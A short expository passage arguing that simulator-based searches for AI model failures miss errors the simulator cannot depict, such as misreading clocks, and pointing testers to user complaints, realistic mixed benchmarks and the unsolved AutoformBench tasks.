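Even a perfect search covers only what the simulator can draw and describe. A program that varies shapes, colours and numbers won't reveal that a model misreads clocks. Testers have to find such failures outside the suite, for example through users' complaints or a mixed benchmark with realistic tasks. They could start with the 59 mathematical tasks in *AutoformBench* that no model solved, although those results don't show which ability is missing.
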